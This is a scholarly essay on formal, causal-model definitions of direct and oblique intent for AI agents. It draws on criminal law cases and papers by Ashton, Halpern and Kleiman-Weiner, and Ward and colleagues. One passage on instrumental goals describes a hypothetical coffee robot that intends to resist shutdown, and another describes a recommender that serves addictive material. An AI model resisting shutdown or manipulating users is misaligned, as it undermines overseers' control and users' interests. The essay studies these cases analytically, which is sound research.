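# Indirect intent and moral responsibility in formal models of AI agents

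## Foreseen harm that an agent does not aim at

Lawyers and moral philosophers ascribe indirect intent to a person for a harm that the person foresaw as near-certain but did not aim at. Lawyers also call this oblique intent. Such a harm is a side effect, meaning an outcome that is neither the agent's end nor a means to it. With direct intent, the more familiar kind, the agent acts in order to bring an outcome about, as an end or as a means. Computer scientists have taken up this distinction from criminal law and moral philosophy because they want a definition of intent precise enough to apply to software that makes decisions.

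The standard example is a bomb on a plane. In *Reform of Offences against the Person* (2015), the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, describes a man who places a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not aim to kill the passengers, but he knows that they are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes. The bomb has only a 50% chance of going off, which matters for the exact legal definition of indirect intent. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, Ashton (2021) makes the bomber the owner of the plane and gives him a harmless alternative, going shopping. The owner says that he never desired anyone's death, and he may well be telling the truth. If only direct intent counted, that would be a defence to murder. Ashton observes that anyone accused of a serious crime could then claim to have been aiming at something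 else.

### Purpose, knowledge and the lesser grades

The Law Commission thought the meaning of direct intent obvious, and it more or less is in the plane case, where the owner wants the money. The legal idea is still a little wider than "wanting". Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, a survey of the criminal law for computer scientists, notes that people can aim at things they do not enjoy, as a dentist's patient does when he has a tooth pulled. They can also aim at unlikely results. A gunman who fires from so far off that he will probably miss still intends to hit his victim. Direct intent also covers the means a person uses to reach an end. An English court held in 1960 that a man who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption had intended to corrupt a public official. A result can therefore be directly intended even if it is unlikely, whereas indirect intent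 requires the agent to have been almost certain of it.

American lawyers have a tidier vocabulary. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, a template that many states have adopted at least in part, has four grades of fault. They apply to the result of an action as follows, using the plane as an example.

| Grade | What it requires | An owner who fits it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It is the person's conscious object to cause the result | Bombs the plane in order to kill those aboard |
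| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | Bombs the plane for the insurance, knowing that those aboard will die |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, a gross departure from what a law-abiding person would do | Sends the plane up with a fuel leak that he knows could start a fire |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk but is not, a gross departure from reasonable care | Never has the plane inspected and so never learns of the leak |

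Each grade includes those below it, so proof of purpose is also enough where a statute requires only knowledge. Under the Code, "intentionally" means purposely. A lawyer applying it would say that the insurance bomber killed his passengers knowingly but not intentionally, whereas an English jury may find that he intended to kill them. The two systems differ partly in their labels, since both can treat him as a very serious offender.

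The knowledge grade does not depend on whether the agent's goal was bad. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Second Draft of Report No. 2* gives the example of a child-rights advocate who blows up a factory that relies on child labour. Although her cause is sympathetic and she would prefer not to injure the night guard, she kills knowingly because she is practically certain that the guard will die.

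The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and intentional action. Suppose a man is paid to pump water into a house and keeps pumping after he realises that the water is poisoned. On the encyclopedia's account, he poisons the inhabitants intentionally, although he does not intend to harm them. A theory of one of these concepts can therefore be mistaken for a theory of the other. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) formalises the intention with which an agent acts, because it concerns the agent's reasons for its decision. In the paper's insurance example, Bob burns down his garage for the payout, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car.

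### The plane case in equations

A causal model is a set of variables with equations that give how each variable depends on others. Ashton uses six main variables for the plane, each equal to 1 if the thing happens and 0 if it does not. B stands for the decision to place the bomb, P for the bomb's being aboard, E for the explosion, I for the insurance payment, D for the deaths of everyone aboard, and S for going shopping. In the simplest version, where nothing can go wrong with the plan, the equations are:

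- P = B
- E = P
- I = E
- D = E
- S = not B

Ashton's full model has three more variables, which represent chance. They determine whether the bomb detonates, whether the insurer pays after an explosion and whether people die in one. Setting all three to 1 gives the equations above, and the outcome then depends only on the owner's choice. P, E, I and D all equal 1 and S equals 0 if he places the bomb, and the values reverse if he does not.

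The insurance payout and the deaths both depend on the explosion, but neither depends on the other. The insurer would pay the same amount if the aircraft were empty. The deaths are therefore a side effect of the fraud rather than a means to the payout, even though in practice the owner cannot get the money without causing them.

Decision theory also uses numbers for how much the agent values each outcome. Ashton gives the owner 100 for the insurance, 1 for shopping and an unspecified negative value for the deaths. If that value is −20, the owner minds killing people, but placing the bomb is still worth 100 − 20 = 80 to him. Shopping is worth 1, so he places the bomb.

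Where the results are uncertain, the agent compares expected utilities. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome, given the action) × U(outcome)

The Law Commission's bomb has a 50% chance of detonating, so the plan has an expected value of 0.5 × 80 = 40. Ashton also considers a bomb with a 1.5% chance of detonating. Planting it is still better than going shopping, because its expected value is 0.015 × 80 = 1.2 and shopping yields 1. The owner would go shopping instead only if the chance of detonation fell below 1.25%.

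### Two owners with the same scores

We call this owner the fraudster. A second owner, the assassin, has no interest in the insurance. He values the deaths at 80 and shopping at 1, so he places the bomb too.

The two men give their options identical scores however unreliable the bomb is, because its reliability scales both totals equally. Yet only one of them is trying to kill the passengers. Standard decision theory ranks actions by their totals, so any pair of values for the money and the deaths that adds up to 80 would produce the same ranking. A prosecutor who knew only that each man preferred bombing to shopping, and by how much, could not tell which one intended the deaths.

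The owners differ in how each would respond if the world were different, and interventions in a causal model can be used to work out those responses. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. This is different from learning the variable's value. Someone who learns that nobody died will infer that no bomb went off, and so that the insurer paid nothing. But if someone sets D to 0 by intervention, perhaps by giving every passenger a parachute, the plane still explodes and the insurer still pays, because an intervention affects only the variables that depend on the one it sets.

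| Change to the model | Fraudster: bomb / shop | Assassin: bomb / shop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 / 1 | 80 / 1 |
| Set D to 0 (nobody dies) | 100 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| Set I to 0 (no payment) | −20 / 1 | 80 / 1 |
| Set E to 0 (no explosion) | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |

If the explosion could not kill anyone, the fraudster would be even more willing to cause it, while the assassin would look for another method. If the insurer would not pay, the assassin would still want the explosion and the fraudster would look for another method. Preventing the explosion would stop both of them, because the insurance money and the deaths both depend on it.

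Calculations of this sort require utilities for combinations of events that the ordinary equations rule out, because interventions produce such combinations. Ashton asks whether the owner should get the value of an insurance payment in the impossible case where the insurer pays and the plane has not exploded. In the table, the value attaches to the money itself, so he does. A modeller could instead attach it only to a payment that follows an explosion, and Ashton notes that whether the explosion counts as intended depends on choices like this.

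Whether an agent intends an outcome usually depends on its subjective model, which represents what the agent itself believes. An owner may wrongly believe that his plane is flying empty. In fact D = E, but in his subjective model D stays at 0 whatever he does. He did not foresee the deaths as near-certain, so he did not indirectly intend them, though he may be reckless or negligent about them. Ward and colleagues make the point about subjective models with an old example from the philosophy of action. A man sets out to kill his uncle, loses control of his car from nerves and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and he killed him, but he did not intend to kill him by running over that pedestrian.

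The fraudster and the assassin differ more clearly in their policies than in a single choice about one flight. A policy is a rule that tells an agent what to do in each situation it may observe. Suppose the owner can read the passenger list before deciding, and that half of all flights are empty. He has four policies: always bomb, never bomb, bomb only full planes, or bomb only empty ones. The fraudster does best by always bombing, for an expected utility of 90 (the average of 80 from a full plane and 100 from an empty one). The assassin does best by bombing only full planes, for an expected utility of 40.5, because an empty plane is worth nothing to him and he would rather go shopping. Both men bomb full planes, so an investigator would need to see what they do about empty ones to tell them apart, and real investigators often have evidence from only one flight.

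Conversely, the same values can support quite different conduct. Ward and colleagues describe a recommendation algorithm that receives a utility of 1 if a user watches and 0 if not. The user likes either comedy or drama, and will watch anything that matches that preference or anything addictive. The algorithm can match the user's taste or always serve addictive material. Both policies are certain to earn 1, so maximising expected utility gives the algorithm no reason to choose the decent one.

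### What a theory of intent has to settle

The plane case leaves three questions open. One is which outcomes the agent intends. Knowing the agent's utilities helps but is not enough to answer this, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) show with another bombing example in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus will lunch with Sibella. In one version he gains 100 from Rufus's death and nothing from Sibella's; in the other he gains 50 from each. The natural test is to ask whether he would still have planted the bomb if it could not affect whether a given victim died. This works well when he wants only Rufus dead. When he wants both dead, he would have planted the bomb to kill either one alone, so the test implies that he intends neither death, which is absurd. This problem is technical and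 has technical repairs, but no change to the mathematics will settle whether the deaths the fraudster foresees should count as intended.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner report general agreement that moral responsibility involves causation, blameworthiness and intention. Their measure of blameworthiness leaves out intention. It starts from how much more likely the action made the bad outcome than an alternative action would have, and for the deaths on the plane that difference is 1 for both the fraudster and the assassin. Criminal law, by contrast, generally sets the severity of punishment by the offender's state of mind. But intent alone is not enough for guilt. Ashton notes that nobody wants to convict a surgeon who is certain to injure a patient in a risky operation to save the patient's life.

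Software is not a legal person, so at present it cannot commit crimes, but it can do things that would be crimes if a person did them, including things its makers never instructed it to do. Ashton expects such harms to arise mostly as side effects, from systems that pursue one objective with little common sense. If the makers did not intend the harm and the system cannot be guilty, there may be no one who is criminally responsible. Lawyers and philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

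It can also be hard to find evidence of what an agent foresaw. Ashton recalls an English trial judge who told the jury that nobody can take the top off a man's head and look at his intent, and suggests that an investigator can do almost that with an algorithm. This seems too hopeful because, as Ashton concedes, some learning systems choose actions without explicitly predicting any results, so there is no stored forecast of the deaths to find. Ward and colleagues, writing three years later, say that the causal beliefs of real AI systems are hard to examine, so they turn to the systems' behaviour.

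Many researchers prefer not to speak of a machine's intent because they worry that words like "believes" and "intends" imply a human-like mind. Ward and colleagues cite a study of manipulation that describes a system only as acting as if it were pursuing an incentive, and a study of lying by language models that leaves intent out of its definition because intent has no clear meaning for these models.

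A formal definition avoids much of this difficulty by replacing the word "intent" with conditions that someone can check. In the plane example, the conditions would concern the options open to the system, the results it predicts or responds to, and what it would do if the deaths, or the money, were no longer at stake. A program that controlled the bomb could meet or fail these conditions whether or not it had any experiences. Ashton assumes that intent does not require a human brain. A philosopher who thinks that real intention requires consciousness can reject that assumption and deny that a machine without consciousness has intent, but would still have to accept the finding that the program no longer plants the bomb when nobody is aboard.

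## The view that an agent intends only its reasons for acting

On one view, an agent intends only the outcomes that gave it a reason to act. Ward and colleagues give the example of a woman who waters her plants to make them grow. She intends their growth, because she would no longer want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway. The same test applies to the fraudster who bombs a plane for the insurance money. He would not plant the bomb if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, but he would still plant it if the passengers were going to die anyway, because he would still want the money. On this view, he intends the payment but not the deaths.

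The best argument for the view is that an agent's reasons explain how it acts when circumstances change. Someone who knew the aims of the fraudster and the assassin could predict that only the fraudster would bomb an empty plane, and that only the assassin would go ahead without the insurance. A list of everything the fraudster foresaw, including the deaths and the wreckage, would not help anyone predict what he would do.

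On this view, an agent also intends the means to its ends. Beddor and Goldstein's *A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention* starts from the puzzle that rationality requires people to intend the means to their ends, but not every consequence they foresee. The guarantee test likewise counts means as intended without counting every foreseen consequence. The fraudster may not like explosions, but he intends this one, because he would not need a bomb if the plane were going to explode anyway. Ashton calls the requirement to intend the means "means-end consistency" and lists it among the conditions that any definition of direct intent should meet.

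The guarantee test also fits a well-known pair of moral cases. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one man. In the loop variant, the side track rejoins the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that people typically judge pulling the lever less permissible in the loop. On the guarantee test, the person at the lever intends the collision in the loop, because if it were guaranteed, the five would be saved without pulling the lever. In the ordinary case, the collision does not help save the five, so the person does not intend it.

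### From the test to an inequality

In a 2015 study of moral judgement, Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues turned the test into a definition using an influence diagram, a graph with separate nodes for decisions, outcomes and utilities. As Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe the definition, the agent's intention is a minimal set of nodes that, if fixed, would make some other action at least as good as the one the agent chose.

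The 2018 definition keeps this idea but uses causal models, and it allows the agent to be uncertain which model and which circumstances are the real ones. It also adds a reference set, written REF(a), which contains the alternatives to be compared with the actual action a. When the set has only one member, that member is the reference action. The agent intends to affect the outcome variables O by doing a if some set O′ that includes O meets two conditions:

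- (a) EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′, with O′ fixed as under a), taking the best a′ in REF(a)
- (b) for every strict subset O* of O′, EU(a) > max EU(a′, with O* fixed as under a), again taking the best a′ in REF(a)

The left side of (a) is what the agent expects from the action it chose. The right side is what it could expect from the best alternative if the variables in O′ still took the values that a would have given them and all other variables followed from the alternative as usual. If the inequality holds, the agent gains nothing more by doing a once the variables in O′ are fixed. Condition (b) requires O′ to be minimal, so no smaller set can satisfy (a), including the empty set, which fixes no variables.

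The definition uses the larger set O′ to handle agents with more than one reason for acting. Suppose Louis gains 50 from Rufus's death and 50 from Sibella's, so that planting his bomb is worth 100 to him, ignoring the risk of prison. Doing nothing is worth 50 to him if only one of the deaths is guaranteed, but 100 if both are, which equals the value of planting the bomb. The two deaths together therefore form a minimal set, and he intends both. If he instead gains 100 from Rufus's death and nothing from Sibella's, guaranteeing Rufus's death is enough by itself, and condition (b) excludes Sibella's.

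### What the owner of the plane intends

The owner has only two options, so the reference action for bombing is shopping. Bombing is worth 80 to the fraudster, which is 100 for the insurance minus 20 for the deaths. The table gives the value of shopping when various outcomes happen anyway.

| Guaranteed even if he goes shopping | Value of shopping | At least 80? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | No |
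| Insurance payment (I) | 101 | Yes |
| Explosion (E) | 81 | Yes |
| Bomb aboard (P) | 81 | Yes |
| Deaths (D) | −19 | No |
| Payment and deaths (I and D) | 81 | Yes, but I is enough |

The fraudster intends to affect the payment, the explosion and the presence of the bomb. A guaranteed explosion is worth less to him than a guaranteed payment because it also kills the passengers, but he still prefers it to bombing because he can go shopping instead. The deaths fail the test by a wide margin when only they are guaranteed. They pass when the payment is guaranteed too, but only because the payment passes on its own.

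For the assassin, who values the deaths at 80 and the money at nothing, the results are reversed. Shopping is worth 81 to him if the deaths are guaranteed, but only 1 if the payment is guaranteed. The definition therefore distinguishes the two men, even though they rank their options the same way.

Now suppose that the owner gains d from the deaths instead of losing 20. Bombing is worth 100 + d, and shopping with the payment guaranteed is still worth 101. If d is at most 1, guaranteeing the payment is enough for him to choose shopping. If d is 5, bombing is worth 105, so guaranteeing the payment alone is not enough. Guaranteeing the deaths alone is not enough either, because shopping is then worth only 6. Guaranteeing both makes shopping worth 106, which is enough. The payment and the deaths together therefore form a minimal set, so he now intends the deaths as well.

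The threshold is 1 because shopping is worth 1 to the owner. An owner who could spend the day on something worth 50 to him could value the deaths at 40 and still not intend them under the definition. If the payment were guaranteed, he would get 140 by bombing and 150 by staying away. A defender of the definition can say that this man welcomed the deaths but would not have killed for them once he had his money.

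That defence is less convincing when the bomb is unreliable. If it detonates with probability p, bombing is worth p(100 + d). Fixing the payment "as under bombing" means the insurer pays exactly when the bomb would have gone off, so shopping is worth 100p + 1. The owner therefore intends the deaths only if d is greater than 1/p. This threshold is 1 for a perfect bomb, 2 for a 50% bomb, and almost 67 for Ashton's 1.5% bomb. A man who gains 50 from the deaths intends them if he uses either of the first two bombs but not if he uses Ashton's, although he feels the same about the passengers in every case. The lawyers' rule that an unlikely outcome can still be intended holds for an agent with a single motive, such as the assassin, but not for every agent with two.

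### Which smaller sets have to fail

The original condition (b) requires every strict subset of O′ to fail the inequality. Ashton's restatement requires this only of the strict subsets "which also contain O", and this changes the result in the plane example. To test the deaths, take the set of the payment and the deaths, which passes with 81 against 80. Its only strict subset that contains the deaths is the deaths alone, which fails with −19. Ashton's wording does not require the payment alone to fail, so the set counts as minimal and the fraudster intends to affect the deaths. By the same reasoning, he intends to affect his not going shopping.

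The fraudster would then directly intend to kill everyone on board. Under the 2018 definition, the value of an affected variable that the agent intends is the best one that the action might produce. If the bomb is certain to work, death is the only value that bombing can produce, so it is trivially the best. A separate concept of indirect intent would be unnecessary in the case that lawyers use to explain it. Ashton does not draw this conclusion. The original wording is also the one that fits the purpose of the condition, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner introduce to stop Sibella's death from counting as intended when Louis wants only Rufus dead.

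Ashton also makes a mistake in his worked example, where he calls the set O′ minimal although it is not minimal on either wording. He gives the intended set as the payment, the explosion and the bomb's presence, and O′ adds the deaths. With all four variables fixed, shopping is worth 100 + 1 − 20 = 81, so condition (a) holds. Ashton argues that O′ must be minimal because it adds only one variable to the intended set. But removing the deaths from O′ leaves the value at 81, because the guaranteed explosion still causes them. On the original wording, the payment is enough by itself, with a value of 101. Each of the three intended variables does pass the test separately, however, so Ashton is right that the owner intends the payment and does not directly intend the deaths.

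Even the correct wording is problematic when one desired outcome causes another. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who values good grades at 10, a job at 10 and studying at −1. Good grades lead to the job, so studying is worth 19 to her. If good grades were guaranteed, she would also get the job and have 20 without studying. If only the job were guaranteed, she would have 10 without studying, so she would still study. The grades therefore form a minimal set on their own, and the definition implies that she does not intend to get the job. They credit the example to Sander Beckers and fix the problem by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment, which takes over the value of 10 assigned to good grades. The accomplishment and the job then have to be guaranteed together, and she intends both.

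The same thing can happen in the plane example. Suppose the modeller decides that a payment is worth 100 only if it follows an explosion. Shopping is then worth 1 if the payment is guaranteed without an explosion, but still worth 81 if the explosion is guaranteed. The owner now intends the explosion but not the payment, even though the payment was the whole point of the crime. Adding a variable for the money he can spend would bring his goal back into the results. But the modeller would first have to notice the problem, which might not be obvious in a large model of an unfamiliar system.

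### Compared with what?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give an example in which the definition fails if the reference set is everything else the agent could have done, which is the natural choice. A philanthropist can fund a programme that supports five schools and four clinics, or one that supports two schools and five clinics. He values each school and clinic at 1, and running either programme costs him 1. He chooses the first, which is worth 8. If the five schools were guaranteed, the second programme would be worth 9 and he would choose it instead. The schools are therefore a sufficient reason by themselves, and under the definition he does not intend to support the clinics. If his only reference action is doing nothing, neither the schools (5) nor the clinics (4) are enough alone, and he intends to support both.

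A tie between options causes a more serious problem. Suppose the owner has two identical planes, with identical insurance and the same number of passengers, and he bombs one of them. If the reference set includes bombing the other, an alternative is already just as good before anything has been guaranteed. The empty set therefore meets the condition, no larger set can be minimal, and the owner counts as intending nothing, not even to collect the money. The result is sensible again if the reference set contains only shopping.

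Someone has to choose the reference set, and the choice affects the result. In another of the 2018 examples, a young man takes a job that will earn him $1,000 and impress his girlfriend, rather than one that will earn him the same and please his parents. He intends both to earn the money and to impress her if the alternative is having no job, but only to impress her if the alternative is the job his parents wanted. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest including the actions that would be appropriate from various points of view, such as the default or the socially best one, and accept that people may disagree about these. This flexibility is reasonable as an account of how people talk, since "Why did you take that job?" can be a question about working or about that job in particular. It is less suitable for a courtroom, where the two sides would have an interest in choosing different reference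 sets.

### Outcomes in particular circumstances

An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending the value it ends up with. A surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death if the patient dies during the operation. The 2018 definition therefore has a further step, in which the agent intends the best value that it considers possible. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that this step fits ordinary speech badly when the result is uncertain. It implies that a person who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the $5 million jackpot, when most people would say that he hopes to. He might also be delighted with $10,000, but the definition does not account for results that are good without being the best.

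Ward and colleagues replace this step by having the agent intend outcomes in particular settings. A setting specifies how every chance factor turns out. In their example, a spy sends false signals to lure enemy submarines into minefields. He intends a submarine to go east in the settings where the mines are to the east, and west where they are to the west. If his signal is lost and the submarine enters a minefield by chance, he did not intentionally cause that.

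They also compare policies rather than single actions. Their inequality for a policy π and an alternative π̂ is:

EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂, with each variable Y in the set fixed as under π, but only in the settings w(Y))

w(Y) is the set of settings in which the agent intends Y to take the value it does. Minimality now applies to these settings as well as to the variables, so no proper subset of either can be enough to make the alternative as good.

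Their test case is the recommendation algorithm that earns utility when a user watches, except that the user now sometimes falls asleep with the app running. The algorithm cannot cause or prevent this, but earns its highest reward when it happens. Suppose that watching awake is worth 1, sleeping with the app on is worth 10, and the user falls asleep one night in five. Serving addictive material has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8. Serving programmes the user dislikes has an expected utility of 2, all of it from the nights of sleep. If the user were guaranteed to watch on the waking nights, the disliked programmes would also yield 2.8. Guaranteeing the sleeping nights as well would add nothing, because the user sleeps through them under either policy, so the minimality condition excludes them. The algorithm therefore intends the user to watch on the waking nights, when its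 choice of material determines whether they do.

The 2018 definition gives the opposite result. It implies that the algorithm intends the user to fall asleep, because that is its best possible outcome, and does not intend the ordinary viewing that it works to produce. Ward and colleagues are right to treat this as a defect. They repair it without discarding the earlier work, showing that an agent that intends to affect a variable under the 2018 definition always intentionally causes at least one of that variable's outcomes under theirs.

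### Causation and instrumental goals

The restriction to settings lets Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its subjective model. An actual cause is, roughly, something without which the outcome would not have happened, possibly with certain other facts held fixed. The proof relies on minimality, which excludes any setting where the alternative policy would have led to the same outcome, because fixing the outcome there changes nothing. Since the model is the agent's own, an owner who plants a dud that he believes will explode still intends the explosion. The result also implies that agents cannot intend outcomes they think they cannot affect, a conclusion Beddor and Goldstein reach from their own theory.

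This definition gives an awkward result when someone acts with a backup. Suppose the assassin knows that an accomplice will bomb the plane if he does not, and that he gets a fee worth 5 for doing it himself. Bombing is worth 85 to him, and shopping is worth 81 because the passengers will die anyway. Guaranteeing the fee raises shopping to 86, so he intends to collect the fee. The passengers die whichever option he chooses, so on this definition he does not intentionally cause their deaths, even though he wants them dead and his own bomb kills them. Ward and colleagues adapt their definition of actual causation from Halpern's 2016 book *Actual Causality*. That definition would count his bomb as an actual cause of the deaths, because it lets us hold the accomplice's inaction fixed. Neither their definition of intent nor the 2018 one allows anything similar.

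AI safety researchers are particularly interested in means, or instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve something else. In Ward and colleagues' example, a robot that has to fetch coffee must get the beans, operate the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off first. The robot intends all three steps because, if any one of them were guaranteed, it could change its policy and skip that step. The definition gives the same result if the robot's only alternative is to do nothing and the coffee requires all three steps. Guaranteeing the beans alone would then be useless, but guaranteeing all three steps would produce the coffee and guaranteeing only two would not, so the three form a minimal set. The robot therefore intends to resist shutdown even if nobody has given it a desire to stay switched on.

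A diagram can show which outcomes an agent could intend. Its arrows run from each variable to those that depend directly on it, and the agent's utility is one of the variables. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path of arrows runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. Conversely, wherever such a path exists, some choice of equations and probabilities would make the agent intend the outcome. Tom Everitt and colleagues had found the same graphical conditions for what they call an instrumental control incentive, a formal version of an instrumental goal. An agent has such an incentive if it would gain or lose by being able to control an outcome separately from the other effects of its decision.

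The match is imperfect, as the plane example shows. One path runs from planting the bomb through the payment to the fraudster's utility, and another runs through the deaths, because he minds them. He even has an instrumental control incentive over the deaths, since bombing would be worth 100 rather than 80 if he could set them to what they would be if he went shopping, namely none. He would use that control to save the passengers. The fraudster and the assassin can therefore have the same diagram, and we need the numbers to tell which of them intends to kill. In Ward and colleagues' drawing of the garage fire, the diagram does rule out an intention to destroy Alice's car, but only because Bob does not care about the car. A designer could use the graphical test to show that a system has no intention regarding some outcome, but an outcome that passes the test is not necessarily one the system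 is pursuing.

### Where the definitions stop

Ward and colleagues restrict their results to agents that make one decision, but that decision can be the choice of a policy for a long series of moves. They argue that choosing a policy also accounts for commitment, because it settles the agent's later actions. They leave models with several separate decisions to future work.

The amount of calculation also grows quickly. A model with n outcome variables has 2ⁿ sets of them, so the six rows of the plane table would become more than a million in a model with 20 variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that deciding whether an agent intends an outcome belongs, in the worst case, to a class of problems thought to be harder than NP-complete ones. They expect practical cases to be easier, because agents seldom act for more than a few reasons. If no more than k outcomes matter together, the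 amount of calculation grows with n only as a polynomial of degree k.

A more basic restriction is that someone has to know the agent's utilities, and the agent has to act on them. Suppose that the owner assigns the deaths a utility of −150. Bombing is worth −50 to him and shopping is worth 1, but he panics about his debts and plants the bomb anyway. Shopping is better even with nothing guaranteed, so the empty set passes, and under the definition he intends nothing, not even the insurance payment he did it for. People often act against their better judgement, and they still have aims when they do. Ward and colleagues also give a test that uses only behaviour, but they can show that it agrees with this definition only for agents that choose optimally under every change to their environment.

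*Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions* (Compagno and Zennaro, 2026) keeps something close to the guarantee test but drops the assumption of rationality. In this account, an agent sets its action according to what would happen to a goal variable if the agent did nothing. A person who wants a warm room turns on the heater if the room would otherwise be cold, and leaves it off if the room is already warm. To find out why someone smokes, an experimenter would intervene separately on the pleasure and on the tar in the lungs. If the smoker stops when the pleasure is removed but not when the tar is removed, the pleasure was the goal. The rule linking the goal to the action need not be the best one, so the panicking owner can still be bombing the plane for the money.

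They criticise models with decision and utility nodes, including those of Ward and colleagues, for turning the agent into one more mechanism within the system. They also say that linking an action's effects back to the action creates a causal loop. The second criticism does not seem to apply to Ward and colleagues, whose diagrams have no loops by definition. Their agent takes the effects into account by calculating expected utility, and no arrow runs from the payment back to the bomb.

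Compagno and Zennaro assume that the agent knows the true causal structure of the system, so their approach cannot represent an owner who wrongly thinks that a bomb on his plane cannot hurt anyone. Ward and colleagues can represent him by giving him a subjective model. Compagno and Zennaro say that for systems where their assumption is unrealistic, a model would have to include the agent's state of knowledge, and they refer to Halpern and Friedenberg's *Intents in Actions* (2025), a paper presented at a conference on artificial intelligence and law.

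All three definitions, from 2015, 2018 and 2024, define direct intent. Ward and colleagues go through Ashton's list of requirements, one of which is that side effects can be indirectly intended, and say that their definition does not count side effects as intentional. With the deaths valued at −20, the fraudster does not intend them whether the bomb has a 1.5% chance of detonating or is certain to go off. His confidence that the passengers will die affects how much he expects to gain from the plan, but it does not make their deaths one of his reasons for carrying it out.

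## The view that near-certain side effects are intended too

On a broader view of intent, the fraudster intends the passengers' deaths simply because he is certain that they will die if his bomb works, whatever his reasons for planting it. Jeremy Bentham, the philosopher who introduced the idea of oblique intent, gave the example of a hunter who shoots at a stag, knowing that he is just as likely to hit King William II. Bentham thought that if the king died, the hunter would have killed him intentionally, though obliquely. Henry Sidgwick, a later utilitarian, similarly proposed in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that in exact moral and legal discussion "intention" should cover all the consequences that a person foresees as certain or probable.

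Sidgwick's reason was that people cannot escape responsibility for a bad result they foresaw by pleading that they did not desire it, either for its own sake or as a means. He thought we choose the unwanted results of our actions along with the wanted ones. The fraudster knows that the bomb will bring both the money and the deaths and that going shopping will bring neither, so in choosing the bomb he chooses both results.

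A defender of the narrower view can reply that choosing a combination does not mean aiming at everything in it. A woman who drives to work chooses to wear down her tyres, but she would be surprised to hear that she intended to. Sidgwick could accept that his usage is odd, because he was proposing a definition for settling questions of responsibility. A court deciding whether to blame someone for a harm has good reason to ask what he knew he was choosing, even though the wear on the woman's tyres does not help anyone predict where she will drive next.

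The broad view also makes the agent's feelings about the side effect irrelevant, so nobody has to find out whether an owner minds the deaths or welcomes them. Under the 2018 definition, how much he gains from the deaths can decide whether he intends them.

### How certain the harm has to be

Under Bentham's hunter example and Sidgwick's word "probable", many people whom lawyers call reckless would count as intending harm. English law has gradually narrowed what counts as intent. In *DPP v Smith* (1961), the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a person intends the natural and probable results of his acts, judged by what a reasonable person would foresee. Parliament changed this in 1967 by requiring juries to decide what the defendant himself intended or foresaw. In *Moloney* (1985), a man shot his stepfather dead in a contest over which of them could load and fire a shotgun faster.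 The House of Lords held that foreseeing a death as probable is not the same as intending it.

The Court of Appeal settled on the phrase "virtual certainty" in *Nedrick* (1986). Jurors could not infer an intent to kill or seriously injure unless they were sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain to result, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that the defendant had realised this.

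The House of Lords endorsed the phrase in *Woollin* (1998), where the difference between a likely harm and a near-certain one decided the case. Stephen Woollin lost his temper with his crying three-month-old son and threw him towards a pram. The baby hit the floor and died. The trial judge had told the jury that foreseeing a "substantial risk" of serious injury could be enough for murder. The Lords thought this test much too wide, quashed the murder conviction and substituted manslaughter. Under Sidgwick's definition, Woollin would have intended any serious injury that he thought probable.

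### Intent, or evidence of it

The Lords also changed one verb in the *Nedrick* direction, from "infer" to "find". Lawyers still disagree about whether foresight of a virtually certain result is a kind of intent or only evidence of it. Lord Steyn wrote in *Woollin* that a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result, which sounds like a definition. But the direction he approved only sets out when jurors may not find intent, not when they must. In *Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), the Court of Appeal treated it as a rule of evidence. The Law Commission's 1993 clause defines a person with the necessary foresight as acting intentionally, while under its 2006 proposal a jury "may" find intent in such a case.

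If foresight is treated as evidence, it is hard to say what it is evidence of. In the plane case, both sides can agree that the owner was not aiming to kill anyone, so further proof that he foresaw the deaths cannot show that he was. A jury that finds he intended to kill must therefore be using a second sense of "intend", as the definitional reading says. Lord Bridge came close to this reading in *Moloney*. He said that foresight belonged to the law of evidence, but also that a man who boards a plane he knows is going to Manchester conclusively shows that he intends to go there.

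The evidential reading is useful in practice because it lets jurors acquit someone who foresaw a death but clearly should not be convicted of murder. Critics of *Woollin* complain that jurors get no guidance on when to do so.

Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts infer intent, impute it and sometimes treat it as a useful fiction in order to allocate blame and manage risk, and that legal intent has never simply described a person's state of mind. This account fits the plane bomber's conviction well. But if a court says that he intended the deaths because he deserves to be punished as a murderer, it cannot then give his intent as the reason he deserves it.

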